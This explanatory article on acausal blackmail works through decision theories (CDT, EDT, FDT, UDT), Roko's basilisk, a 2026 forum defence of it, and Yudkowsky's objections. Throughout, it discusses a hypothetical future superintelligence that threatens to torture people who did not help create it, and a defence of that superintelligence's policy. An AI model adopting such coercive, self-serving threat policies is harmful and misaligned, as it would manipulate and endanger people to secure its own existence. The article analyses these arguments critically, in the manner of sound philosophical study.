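# Acausal blackmail: can a threat from an imagined or future agent influence anyone now?

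## What acausal blackmail is and what it assumes

Acausal blackmail is a supposed kind of threat in which the threatener never contacts the target. The threatener may not exist yet, or may be so far away that no signal could arrive. The target works out, or imagines, that such an agent would punish anyone who refused to do what it wants, and complies to escape the punishment. "Acausal" refers to the missing link: nothing the threatener does can physically reach the target before the target has chosen. The idea belongs to decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. It is best known from Roko's basilisk, a 2010 argument on the discussion forum LessWrong that a future superintelligence would punish people who knew it might exist and did not help to create it. Some writers prefer the name "acausal extortion", as in the title of the forum question *Is acausal extortion possible?*

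### The parts of a threat

Acausal blackmail takes its structure from ordinary threats. The essay *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives an example of an ordinary threat. Alice and Bob each own $10,000. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money, and pressing it costs her $500. She tells Bob that she will press it unless he sends her $1,000.

Her threat has three parts: a demand (the $1,000), a punishment for refusing (Bob loses everything), and a cost to her of punishing him (the $500).

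| What happens | Alice ends with | Bob ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Bob pays | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| Bob refuses and Alice leaves the button alone | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Bob refuses and Alice presses the button | $9,500 | $0 |

Paying leaves Bob with $9,000 for certain. Refusing leaves him with $10,000 if Alice was bluffing and nothing if she was not. If he cares only about money, paying is the better bet when he thinks the chance of her pressing is above 10%.

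The condition separates a threat from plain harm. Scott Anderson points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* that English uses the word "threat" for both. "I'm going to kill you" announces harm, whereas "If you touch that, I'll slug you" ties the harm to the listener's conduct in order to change it. The condition must also be something the listener can affect. Someone who promises to kill you if it rains tomorrow gives you no way to avoid the harm by acting differently, because you can't control the rain. Similarly, if Alice means to wipe out Bob's savings whatever he does, he has a reason to hide his money but no reason to send her any. A future machine that would harm everybody regardless of what they had done would not be blackmailing anyone, though it would still be dangerous.

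Once Bob has refused, pressing the button costs Alice $500 and gains her nothing. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, call a threat non-credible when the threatener will have no interest in carrying it out, and they note that a target who sees this will ignore it. The Effective Altruism Foundation's research agenda makes the same point in game-theoretic terms. Rational players never carry out a threat if they meet only once and plan only moves they would still want to make when the time came.

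Real threateners can get around this by punishing repeatedly to build a reputation, or by removing their own option of backing down. People also punish at a loss without such preparation. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Human players typically reject unfair splits, which the Effective Altruism Foundation treats as equivalent to carrying out a threat.

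### Why threats and offers are hard to tell apart

If pressing the button had earned Alice $500, a purely selfish Alice would have pressed it anyway, and her proposal to hold off for $1,000 would begin to look like a service for sale. *Coercion*, an encyclopedia article by the philosopher Maximilian Kiener, draws the usual distinction between a threat, which is a proposal to make someone worse off if they do not comply, and an offer, which is a proposal to make them better off if they do. Whether a proposal counts as a threat or an offer therefore depends on the situation one compares with, which philosophers call the baseline.

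Robert Nozick, in a 1969 article that still frames the debate, separated a statistical baseline (what normally happens) from a moral one (what ought to happen). In his example, a slave owner beats his slave every morning for no reason, and one day proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer by the statistical baseline but a threat by the moral one. For Alice and Bob the two baselines agree, since people do not normally destroy each other's savings and ought not to. But suppose Alice had been wiping out a stranger's account every Monday for years, and Bob was next on the list. Her proposal to spare him for $1,000 would then leave him better off than he could normally expect, while still denying him what he has a right to. Nozick used whichever baseline the recipient prefers, which makes the slave owner's proposal a threat. Kiener reports that critics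 have attacked both how Nozick drew the two baselines and the weight he gave to the recipient's preference.

Writers on extortion between rational agents tend to look for a baseline that doesn't depend on morality. *Factors of extortion scenarios* compares a proposal with the proposer's "default option", roughly what the proposer would have done if it were just pursuing its own goals. This works for Alice, who would by default keep her $500, but it works badly in other cases. A pure egoist would by default walk past an accident, so a law that punishes people for failing to help counts as extortion under this definition, though most people think the law is legitimate. Payoffs don't distinguish extortion from trade either, because paying Alice to leave her button alone has the same structure as haggling over a sale, in that both sides end up better off than if the talks break down. Anyone who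 hopes to accept all offers and refuse all threats therefore needs to know the threatener's default, which is a lot to know about an agent one has never met.

### A threat that nobody sends

In ordinary blackmail, the target receives a message, usually with some evidence. The economist Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, described how negotiators can gain by limiting their own choices. A buyer values a house at $20,000 and wants the seller to believe that he will not go above $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Paying more would now leave him worse off than not buying, and he only has to show the seller the contract. This is precommitment, binding oneself in advance to an act one would otherwise have no reason to perform. Alice could do it too, by signing a contract to forfeit $2,000 if Bob refuses and she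 fails to press the button. After a refusal, pressing would be cheaper than not pressing. Schelling insisted that such devices work only if the other side can see and understand them, so Alice would need to show Bob the contract.

Suppose the sums are the same, but Alice cannot write to Bob because she does not exist yet. She is a computer program that engineers will switch on in thirty years, when Bob will still be alive and still have his savings. Today he can put $1,000 into an account that will pass to her. When she starts running, she will check the account and, if it is empty, she may press the button.

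LessWrong's page on Roko's basilisk tells much the same story with the names swapped, and adds the assumption the threat depends on: the earlier agent knows the later agent's source code exactly. If Bob has read Alice's program and found an instruction to punish him if the account is empty, he knows about the punishment as surely as if she had told him. A causal channel, meaning a physical route by which one agent affects another, runs only from Bob to Alice. His choice determines what she finds in the account, and she can't change that choice. In versions where the two agents live in regions that can never exchange signals, there is no causal channel in either direction.

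Alice has no obvious reason to press the button. The money is either in the account or not, and pressing the button thirty years later cannot put it there. Anyone who thinks she might press it anyway has to believe that her way of deciding is connected to Bob's choice by something other than cause and effect.

### How choices can match without one causing the other

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, explain the connection with two pocket calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If somebody types 6288 + 1048 into each and one shows 7336, you can be fairly sure that the other does too, although neither sent the other anything. They match because they compute the same function. Two calculators on Earth share some history, which could be called a common cause. But Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a calculator built by humans and one built by aliens on the other side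 of the universe would also show the same sum, with no history in common.

They call this relation subjunctive dependence. Two systems have it when both compute the same function, so that each one's behaviour depends on the function's output. A coincidental similarity does not count. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris instead would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

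Two agents' choices can match in the same way if the agents reason alike. The standard illustration is a prisoner's dilemma played against an exact copy of oneself. In LessWrong's version, the two players are separated, and each picks "cooperate" or "defect".

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | $10 each | You $0, copy $15 |
| You defect | You $15, copy $0 | $1 each |

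Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected effects. A CDT agent's act has no effect on its copy, so the agent treats the copy's move as fixed but unknown. Let q be the probability that the copy cooperates. Cooperating is worth 10q dollars on average, and defecting is worth 15q + (1 − q), or 1 + 14q. Defecting is better by 1 + 4q, which is at least a dollar whatever q is. So the agent defects, the copy reasons the same way and defects too, and each collects $1.

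Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. If you learned that you had cooperated, you would infer that your copy had too and that you would get $10, whereas if you learned that you had defected, you would expect only $1. An EDT agent therefore cooperates. The copy need not be perfect. If it matches your move with probability m, cooperating has an expected value of 10m and defecting has one of 15 − 14m, so cooperating is better when m is above 62.5%.

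Logical decision theories are a family of newer views on which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure is run or predicted. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, proposed timeless decision theory (TDT), and the cryptographer Wei Dai followed with updateless decision theory (UDT). Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out functional decision theory (FDT) in 2017. An agent that follows one of these theories reasons that the copy is doing the same calculation it is. If the calculation ends in "cooperate", both get $10, and if it ends in "defect", both get $1, so the agent cooperates.

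### Newcomb's problem

A good predictor can take the place of an exact copy, which is rare. The physicist William Newcomb devised a problem with such a predictor, now called Newcomb's problem, and Nozick published the first philosophical analysis of it in 1969. You face two boxes and may take both or only box B. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque. Before you choose, a predictor with an excellent record put $1,000,000 in box B if she predicted that you would take only that box, and left it empty if she predicted that you would take both.

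Let p be the probability that her prediction is right. Conditional on taking only box B, you expect 1,000,000p dollars. Conditional on taking both, you expect $1,000 for certain plus the million in the cases where she got you wrong, which is 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − p). One box beats two when

1,000,000p > 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p

and so when p is above 0.5005. A predictor who is right 50.05% of the time, barely better than a coin, is the break-even point. With the 99% accuracy that Yudkowsky and Soares assume, the expectations are $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two.

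An EDT agent therefore takes one box. A CDT agent takes both, because the predictor has left and the contents can no longer change. Whatever the chance that box B is full, the CDT agent calculates that taking both is worth exactly $1,000 more than taking one. An agent following a logical decision theory takes one box because the predictor reached her prediction by modelling the agent's own reasoning, in effect using a copy of the agent. David Lewis argued in 1979 that the prisoner's dilemma with a psychological twin and Newcomb's problem are the same problem in two settings.

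EDT and the logical theories agree so far, but they disagree about the smoking lesion problem. It describes an imaginary world where smoking does not cause cancer, but a hidden lesion causes both cancer and the love of smoking. EDT in its simple form tells the agent not to smoke, because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion, though more elaborate versions avoid this result. A CDT agent smokes. An FDT agent also smokes, because a statistical link between the lesion and smoking is not enough to change its choice. The lesion does not model anybody's reasoning, and its presence does not depend on the outcome of that reasoning.

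The decision theories disagree again in Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. This case bears more directly on threats because the agent takes the loss after the other party has acted. A driver who is very good at detecting lies finds an agent dying in the desert and will take her to the city only if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. Once she is in the city, paying gains her nothing. CDT and EDT agents would both keep the money at that point, so the driver, who can tell, leaves them behind. An FDT agent would pay, so she gets the lift. Alice, finding an empty account thirty years later, also faces a loss whose only possible benefit lies in the past.

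| Problem | CDT | EDT (simple form) | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma with a copy | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes | Take one box | Take one box |
| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Refrain | Smoke |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, once in the city | Keep the money | Keep the money | Pay |

Philosophers have not settled which theory is right. Nozick remarked that nearly everyone finds the answer to Newcomb's problem obvious, but that people divide almost evenly over what it is. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39.0% favoured taking both boxes and 31.2% favoured taking one. When critics object that CDT agents end up poor, defenders of CDT reply that the predictor rewards irrationality and that rational agents are not to blame for this. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that she rewards only the choice she foresees, however the agent arrives at it,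 and that anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box. They also admit a serious gap in their own theory, FDT. An FDT agent has to ask what would happen if a fixed function gave a different output. This is rather like asking what would follow if 6288 + 1048 were some other number, and nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason about that.

### The conditions

Acausal blackmail needs more than an unusual decision theory. For Bob to have a reason to pay an Alice who does not yet exist, at least four things must hold:

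1. Alice will exist. If the engineers never switch her on, or build something else, nobody presses the button.
2. She can identify refusers. She must be able to tell that Bob in particular knew of the demand and left the account empty, and she must be able to reach him or something he cares about.
3. She would follow through, spending the $500 after it has stopped being able to influence anyone. A CDT agent would not, since pressing the button cannot change the past.
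4. Bob's choice depends on her policy, where a policy is a rule that fixes what she does in every situation she might face.

The last condition, that Bob's choice depends on Alice's policy, is the least obvious. Suppose Bob has heard a rumour about Alice and is 40% likely to pay, whether or not her program contains the instruction to punish. The instruction then earns her nothing extra, and it costs her $500 in the 60% of cases where he refuses, an expected loss of $300. Now suppose Bob reads the code well enough to be 90% likely to pay a real punisher and only 10% likely to pay a harmless Alice. The instruction then brings in an extra $800 on average, at an expected cost of $50. The gap between Bob's two probabilities measures how much his choice depends on her policy. It is zero with the rumour and 80 percentage points with the code. A frightened Bob could be in either situation and be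 unable to tell which.

Conditions 3 and 4 are also in tension. Yudkowsky observed in a 2014 statement, reproduced on LessWrong's page, that Alice would do best if Bob believed in the punishment and she never had to carry it out. Bob therefore needs to know enough about her to rule out a bluff, and she cannot send him any proof.

There are roughly three views on which of these conditions could hold and for whom. The first, which underlies Roko's original argument, is that a future agent that had precommitted to punishing could coerce people alive today because they can foresee what it would do. The second is that an imagined threat has only the power its target gives it, because no human can model such an agent closely enough to give it a reason to punish. The forum post *Worrying less about acausal extortion* takes this view and advises anxious readers to think about something else. A commenter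 on that post raised the third view, that such threats probably fail between humans and AIs today but could become a real problem once advanced AI exists.

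## The case that a precommitted future agent could coerce people now

The view that a future agent could coerce people alive today is modeled on nuclear deterrence. A country with nuclear weapons may threaten to destroy the cities of anyone who destroys its own. Retaliating after an attack would save nobody, but the threat may prevent the attack. An agent can therefore benefit from being bound to a punishment that will be pointless by the time it is carried out.

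### What a threatener gains by being bound

Schelling extended his account of bargaining in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), observing that a threat is costly when it fails, whereas a promise is costly when it succeeds. Suppose Bob will pay Alice 90% of the time, whether she threatens him or offers him a reward. If she promises him $500 for paying, she will spend $450 on average. If she instead threatens to spend $500 on punishing him for not paying, she will spend only $50 on average.

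Bob can be much less reliable than that before the threat stops being worthwhile. Let p be the chance that he pays if Alice has a policy of punishing, and q the chance that he pays if she has none. With a demand of $1,000 and a punishment that costs her $500, the policy brings her 1,000p − 500(1 − p) dollars on average, and having no policy brings her 1,000q. The policy is better when

p > (1,000q + 500) / 1,500

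If Bob would pay Alice 10% of the time when she doesn't punish refusal, she gains from punishing it as long as he would then pay more than 40% of the time. Her threat could fail more than half the time and still leave her better off.

Alice doesn't have to punish every refusal either. Schelling wrote a chapter on threats that the threatener carries out only with some probability. Punishment would cost Bob $10,000, so a one-in-five chance of it costs him $2,000 on average, which is still more than the $1,000 Alice wants. Each refusal then costs Alice $100 on average instead of $500. A threatener can punish less often when the punishment is worse for the target.

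All of this assumes that Alice is bound. Schelling's house buyer bound himself with a contract, but a person can also do it by delegating the decision. Schelling mentioned the use of thugs and sadists to collect extortion money. An employer who might shrink from violence if the victim refuses to pay can leave the decision to someone who won't.

### If the threat is rational, is the punishment?

The philosopher Gregory Kavka considered a threatener who has no contract or hired thug to enforce the threat and can only resolve to retaliate. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), he described situations in which intending to retaliate would very probably prevent a terrible wrong, although actually retaliating would kill innocent people without doing any good. Forming the intention seems right even though acting on it seems wrong, which conflicts with the common belief that it is wrong to intend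 a wrong act. Kavka also argued that a good and rational person can't sincerely intend to retaliate if she knows she would have no reason to do it. To protect everyone, she might have to corrupt herself into someone who would retaliate.

Kavka later presented the same difficulty without the moral question in *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983). A billionaire will pay you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A machine reads your intention, and the money arrives in the morning, before you are due to drink. You don't have to drink the toxin to keep the money. But you know that by the afternoon you will have no reason to drink it, so it is hard to see how you could intend to. Kavka concluded that our intentions depend on our reasons for acting, and that we can't form an intention just because having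 it would be profitable.

David Gauthier disagreed about deterrence, arguing in *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984) that if adopting the intention to retaliate is rational because it gives the best expected result, then retaliating when deterrence fails is also rational. On his account, a rational agent evaluates whole plans first and uses that evaluation to decide on individual acts. An agent who adopted the best plan but dropped it at the costly step would never really have had the plan, and so could not have had its benefits.

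Derek Parfit thought that this confused whether it is rational to acquire a disposition with whether it is rational to act on it. In an example from his book *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to kill his children unless he opens the safe. The man takes a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a short time, then tells the robber to go ahead. Since threats can no longer influence him, the robber has nothing to gain by carrying one out. Taking the drug was rational, but what the man does under its influence is still irrational. Parfit made this argument against Gauthier in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001).

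By then Gauthier had given up part of his position. *Assure and Threaten* (1994) proposes that going through with a plan is rational only if it leaves the agent better off than if she had never adopted the plan. Parfit's hitchhiker passes this test when she pays the driver, because she is $1,000 poorer but alive. Alice fails it if she presses the button after Bob has refused, because she ends up with $9,500 instead of the $10,000 she would have had if she had never threatened anybody. The revised test therefore supports keeping promises like the hitchhiker's but not carrying out failed threats, so it gives acausal blackmail much less support than Gauthier's first argument would have given.

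Parfit's position still leaves room for deterrence. A threatener can make herself irrational, or build a machine that punishes automatically, so that the punishment will follow whether or not it is rational. But she has to do this before the target chooses. If Alice only starts running in thirty years, any contract she signs will come decades after Bob's decision. Her threat can work only if something other than an ordinary commitment binds her to carry it out.

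### Roko's argument

Roko posted his argument in July 2010 under the title *Solutions to the Altruist's Burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick*. He imagined a benevolent AI. Yudkowsky had proposed that a superintelligence should pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV), roughly what people would want if they knew more and had developed further morally. Roko considered what such an AI might do to people who could have helped to create it, focusing on donors who funded work on existential risks, meaning dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future.

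As LessWrong's page presents it, the argument comes to something like this:

1. Humanity may create a superintelligent AI that pursues its CEV and is powerful enough to have no rivals.
2. Such an AI would do so much good that, by its own standards, it should exist as early and as probably as possible.
3. People alive today can make that more likely by giving money to reduce existential risk, and some of them know it.
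4. The prospect of punishment would lead some of these people to give more.
5. The AI would follow a logical decision theory, so it could take account of how people respond to a policy they foresee, even though they respond before it exists.
6. People who have thought about the argument can model the AI well enough to foresee its policy.
7. The AI would weigh benefits against harms as a utilitarian does, and would hurt some people if enough others gained.
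8. So the AI may have a policy of punishing people who knew about existential risks and did not give everything they could spare.

Roko wrote that even donors could be punished if they gave less than 100% of their disposable income. He also thought the AI would single out people who had considered the argument, because they had a better chance of simulating the AI in their heads. He granted that this would be unjust, but thought it was the kind of injustice a utilitarian would accept.

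The second premise explains why a benevolent agent would make threats. A commenter on the forum gave the motive as saving about 150,000 lives for each day the AI arrives sooner, roughly the number of people who die every day. If frightening a few hundred donors brought the AI forward by a week, it could save about a million people. An agent that only added up lives might accept a great deal of cruelty to save that many. Yudkowsky denied that an AI that tortured or blackmailed people could count as friendly or utilitarian, since torture and blackmail violate ordinary human values.

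Roko had one piece of evidence for the fourth premise, that a threat like this would influence anybody. He reported that a person at the Singularity Institute, the research organisation Yudkowsky had co-founded, was worried enough to have terrible nightmares. This shows that the idea can frighten someone, but Roko did not report that the person had given any more money as a result.

Critics on the forum also asked why the AI would punish anyone when it could reward its creators instead. A defender of the argument replied that a mixture of rewards and punishments would probably work best. Schelling's point about threats gives the defender some support if most people comply, because the AI then has few people to punish, but it favors rewards if most people refuse. If only one potential donor in a thousand would give everything, the AI would have to punish 999 people for each one it persuaded,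 and rewarding that one donor would take far fewer resources.

### What Roko thought should be done

Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI of this kind. He argued that if a machine that maximised humanity's considered values would torment the people who had tried to help it, then giving a powerful machine that goal would be bad for human values. He used Yudkowsky's own decision theory to attack Yudkowsky's proposal.

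Many later accounts reverse this and present the basilisk as a reason to donate or to help build the AI. According to LessWrong, much of the confusion came from RationalWiki, a website critical of the forum, whose editors thought the argument promoted Yudkowsky's programme. Yudkowsky had banned the topic on the forum, so for several years few people there could correct the mistake.

The mistake is easy to make because both readings start from the same claim, that if people build this AI, it will punish those who did not help. Someone who is sure the AI is coming might conclude that he should help, while someone who thinks people still have a choice might conclude, as Roko did, that they should not build it. A commenter on his post objected that threats of torture were more likely to bring a mob with pitchforks to the institute's gates than to bring donations. Roko answered that he was on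 the side of the mob. He wanted to replace the AI's proposed goal with one under which it could not use negative incentives against people who were reducing existential risk.

### How an agent could be committed without announcing anything

Roko wrote that the AI "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors", but the AI he was describing did not exist yet, so it could not have committed itself to anything. A critic on the forum made the same objection to a later defence of the basilisk, arguing that it holds however the agent reasons.

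The case for acausal blackmail needs a way round this, and the logical decision theories seem to offer one. Slate Star Codex's *The Hour I First Believed* (2018) illustrates it with a version of what decision theorists call counterfactual mugging. God tosses a coin. If it lands tails, he will give you $1 million, but only if he predicts that you would have given him $5 had it landed heads. It lands heads, and he asks for the $5.

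Most people would keep their money. They would have received the million only if the coin had landed the other way, and paying can't change how it landed. But if you were designing an AI to face this bet, you would program it to pay. With a fair coin, the program that pays earns an average of $499,997.50 (half of $1,000,000 minus half of $5), and the program that refuses earns nothing. By the same reasoning, before God tosses the coin, you should turn yourself into someone who pays. Slate Star Codex argues that if making a decision is like deciding how you are programmed, you should hand over the $5 even though you made no preparations and already know how the coin landed.

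An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) reasons in this way. In the standard version, according to LessWrong, the agent chooses the best policy rather than the best single act, and sticks to it even when an observation is unwelcome. Gauthier's agent also lets her plans settle her acts, but she adopted her plan at some earlier time, which an updateless agent need not have done. When an updateless agent first considers the matter, it asks which policy would have been best from a standpoint before the observation, then follows it. If this is a sound way to reason, an agent can act as if it had bound itself in advance, even though it never signed or announced anything.

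Alice's position when she finds the account empty resembles that of the person who has just seen heads.

| | God's coin | Alice's account |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent observes | The coin landed heads | The account is empty |
| What the policy costs now | $5 | $500 |
| Where the policy would have paid off | Tails, with $1 million | The case in which Bob pays $1,000 |
| Who has to foresee the policy | God | Bob |

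A commenter on the forum used this reasoning to defend the basilisk against the objection that an AI would gain nothing by punishing anyone. The AI would lose a little in the worlds where people refuse, but it would gain in the worlds where people foresee the punishment and give in. If the gains are larger on average, the commenter argued, the AI should be the kind of agent that punishes. It could commit itself even after people choose, as long as it did so before finding out what they chose. The commenter compared this to taking one box in Newcomb's problem and, more loosely, to threats from people with a fanatical ideology. The ideology harms them badly when someone defies them, but others take their threats seriously because everybody knows they hold it.

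In LessWrong's version with source code, the connection between the two agents is supposed to come from Bob reading Alice's program to work out what she will do. In a sense, he has a copy of Alice running in his head. If Alice follows timeless or updateless decision theory, she can recognise this and reason that her decision about the button comes from the same computation as the result Bob reached thirty years earlier, as with two copies of an agent in a prisoner's dilemma. If she decides that she would press it, Bob will have worked that out. If she follows causal decision theory instead, she will see no such link, and Bob can tell from her code that he is safe.

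The comparison with the prisoner's dilemma is close but not exact, because the two copies there run the same program and face the same choice, while Bob has his own program and faces a different choice from Alice's. Bob's prediction matches Alice's decision about the button, but it doesn't determine whether he pays. He might conclude that she would certainly press the button and still refuse to pay, as someone might who refuses every blackmailer on principle. Alice, who chooses her policy as if he had not yet decided, would have to allow for this. If Bob never pays, her best policy is not to press the button.

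Choosing policies instead of acts therefore explains how Alice could be bound to punish, but it does not show that punishing is her best policy. According to LessWrong, nobody has formally shown that any logical decision theory requires giving in to blackmail, and UDT itself is not yet fully formalised.

### The 2026 restatement

A member of the forum published a longer defence of the argument in April 2026. It replaces the benevolent AI, which many readers had found the least believable part of the story, with any superintelligence whose goals depend on its own existence. Such an AI only has to be indifferent to people. For example, an AI that wants to fill the universe with some pointless object can only do so if somebody creates it, so it has as much reason as Roko's AI to want people to help.

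The post centres on a question that both the AI and the humans are supposed to ask: would a future superintelligence benefit from torturing people to the extent that they declined to help create it? If both answer yes, frightened humans help and the AI benefits from its policy. If both answer no, humans do nothing and the AI has no reason to hurt them. The post concedes that either answer could confirm itself. Alice and Bob are in the same position. Alice gains $1,000 by being a punisher if Bob pays only punishers, but loses $500 if he never pays.

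To decide between the two answers, the post looks at how people actually react. It argues that large numbers of people find the basilisk deeply disturbing, even though others have written many ingenious refutations and people usually care little about remote possibilities. Some of them will probably act on their fear. An AI that considered the matter would know this and conclude that its policy had worked on somebody. The post adds that the argument is so simple and general that nobody can easily claim to be an exception to it.

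Two further steps make the threat seem easier to understand and less dependent on widespread punishment than critics had supposed. The AI could restrict the torture to a few of the worlds where people refused, chosen by some rare, randomly distributed property. This is Schelling's occasional punishment on a larger scale. According to the post, the target needs to understand only the part of the AI that decides whether to punish, not its whole superintelligent mind, and the argument already describes that part.

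The post concludes that someone who had thought deeply about the basilisk, and could no longer be confident that ignoring it was safe, would rationally choose to speed up AI development, which is the opposite of what Roko wanted. The post also treats the question as open because, it claims, no single refutation has won general agreement on the forum. But people can agree that an argument fails while disagreeing about which fault is the worst, and they tend to do so when it has several serious faults.

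The appeal to frightened people is the most original part of the post. But someone who read about the basilisk in 2026 and could not sleep would have been just as frightened if no AI were ever going to punish anyone, because his fear comes from the argument, which is on the internet either way. He is like the Bob who had only heard a rumour about Alice, so an AI would gain nothing from him by really having the policy. The post also allows that as many people may have resolved to refuse as are inclined to give in, and it doesn't count either group.

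The post was poorly received on the forum. One commenter had trouble following its claims and thought it was more about arguments than about reality. As a stricter test, the commenter proposed writing out, at least in rough code, an agent that maximises its goals and talks itself into being blackmailed, and then checking whether each step of its reasoning is valid. The program would need a reason to believe that the blackmailer exists and a reason to let that particular blackmailer, rather than any other possible one, affect its actions. The commenter also asked whether it would ever be rational for an AI to punish a copy of a past person merely because the original had imagined that such a copy might one day exist. The post does not include a worked example of the kind the commenter proposed.

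### What the target can see

In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union has built a machine that will destroy all life on Earth if anyone attacks the country. Nobody can switch it off, so the commitment to retaliate is very strong. But the Soviet leaders are waiting to announce it at a party congress the following week, and an American general has already sent his bombers. Strangelove complains that the whole point of such a machine is lost if you keep it a secret.

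Real deterrers, like Schelling's buyer with his contract, give the target visible evidence of their commitment. A nuclear power tests its missiles where others can watch, publishes its doctrine and holds exercises. The robber in Parfit's example can see the man take the drug and then behave strangely. The dispute over whether retaliation is rational matters less to a target who can see that the threatener has already bound herself to retaliate.

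A future agent cannot show anything to people in the past. The source-code version of the argument avoids this problem by stipulating that Bob has read Alice's program and is certain that somebody will run it. This makes the example clear, but a target in real life cannot read the program of a superintelligence that nobody has designed. Roko's donor and the frightened reader of 2026 have to infer what it would contain from general ideas about what such an agent would want.

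If Bob has to work out Alice's policy without seeing it, his reasoning is circular. Alice benefits from a policy of punishing only if Bob would pay a punisher, and Bob should pay only if Alice has the policy. He could settle the question by reading her code. With only his own reasoning, he can assume either that she punishes or that she doesn't, and either assumption will be consistent with the rest of his reasoning. Schelling's seller doesn't have this problem, because the buyer signed his contract before they negotiated and its terms stay the same whatever the seller guesses.

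## The case that an imagined threat has no power of its own

If Bob can't see Alice's program, he will probably reach the same conclusion about her whether or not she punishes people, in which case she gains nothing by punishing him. Yudkowsky made this the core of his objection to Roko's basilisk, first in an angry comment under Roko's post in July 2010 and then at greater length on Reddit in 2014.

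In 2010 Eliezer Yudkowsky told Roko, partly in capital letters, not to think in detail about superintelligences that might blackmail him, because only sufficiently detailed thinking could give them a motive to follow through. He doubted that anyone foolish enough to try this knew the necessary detail, and he wasn't sure that he knew it himself. Many readers took his reply as a sign that he accepted Roko's argument. He later explained that he had thought Roko's version was obviously wrong but had worried that some variant might work. He had also been shocked that Roko would publicly post an idea he believed was dangerous. By 2014 he was more confident, writing that nobody on Earth had the knowledge to set themselves up for this kind of blackmail, even if they were trying to.

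### Punishing cannot change the past

According to Yudkowsky's 2014 statement, the most blatant obstacle to the basilisk is that a future agent gains nothing by carrying out its threat. He conceded that this objection assumes causal decision theory. He noted that most challenges to the view that rational agents must always defect in a one-off prisoner's dilemma also challenge the objection. An agent that cooperates with its copy, even though its move can't cause the copy's move, might also punish someone for refusing its demand, even though the punishment can't undo the refusal.

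A narrower form of the objection came up in January 2026, when a member of LessWrong asked for a single clear reason not to worry about acausal blackmail, one that would hold even for someone who had already thought about the subject a great deal. One commenter answered that an AI that starts out with CDT might have good reasons to change how it decides, but that those reasons would concern only the future. Suppose Alice is a CDT agent when engineers switch her on. She may see that people will give in to her demands from then on if they know she punishes refusal, and rewrite herself accordingly. But she does this for its effects, and it has no effect on what Bob did thirty years earlier. The new Alice would punish people who refuse her after the change and would leave Bob alone.

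The member who asked the question replied that an AI might learn a logical decision theory before it became powerful, and would then have no reason to go back. The commenter answered that learning about a theory is different from adopting it. The commenter accepted that someone could build an effective agent that punishes people for choices they made before it existed, but said that effective agents don't do this by default.

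Nobody knows which decision theory a future superintelligence would follow, so this objection applies to only some of the agents Bob might fear. The objections below apply even if Alice follows a logical decision theory.

### Why a bluff is better than a punishment

Even if Alice could take account of Bob's foresight, she would do better to bluff, taking his $1,000 with no intention of pressing the button. Yudkowsky compared this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player would most like to defect while the other cooperates in the belief that both will. For a blackmailing AI, defecting means letting people believe in the torture but using no resources to carry it out.

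An earlier discussion on the forum illustrated the comparison with a blackmailer who makes five demands. The victim can meet any number of them. In this comparison, the blackmailer "cooperates" by spending resources on punishment in proportion to the number of demands the victim rejected, and defects by spending nothing, regardless of what the victim did. The blackmailer would therefore prefer to look as frightening as possible beforehand and then not carry out the punishment. The equivalent in Newcomb's problem is to convince the predictor that you will take one box and then take both. Newcomb's problem rules that out by making the predictor very hard to fool, but nothing in Roko's story makes Bob hard to fool.

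A threatener who always bluffs loses credibility if she deals with people repeatedly, because her later victims can find out what happened to the earlier ones. A defender of the basilisk could raise this as a reason for Alice to carry out her threat, but her targets all choose before she exists. Pressing the button in thirty years will not make anyone in the past take her more seriously. She has a reason to be a real punisher only if her targets can somehow tell a real punisher from a bluffer.

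### What the target would have to know

According to Yudkowsky, even two agents who both want to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma must know a good deal about each other before either can do so safely. A participant in the January 2026 thread wrote that, to know enough in the case of blackmail, the target would have to do mathematics about a specific AI design. The calculation would have to cover how well the target can model the AI's model of the target, and whether the AI could tell that the target could distinguish a real threat from a bluff. The participant added that someone who has only philosophised about the subject is nowhere near this, and that the AI would know it. *Worrying less about acausal extortion* suggests that one would want a brain at least the size of a planet before trying to model an AI closely enough to make a specific deal with it, and says that a human who vaguely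 imagines a future AI "does not count".

The member who started the thread was not persuaded that the model has to be so detailed. Nobody can predict the exact moves of Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, but anyone who knows the rules can predict that it will usually give up a pawn rather than a queen. Similarly, people might know that a superintelligence would want to exist even if they knew little else about it.

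Knowing that a future AI would want to exist doesn't show whether it would carry out its threat, because a bluffing AI would want to exist just as much as a punishing one. A poker player knows that her opponent wants her chips, but this doesn't help her work out whether he is bluffing. Similarly, Bob can't infer from Alice's wanting his money that she will spend $500 when it can no longer bring her anything.

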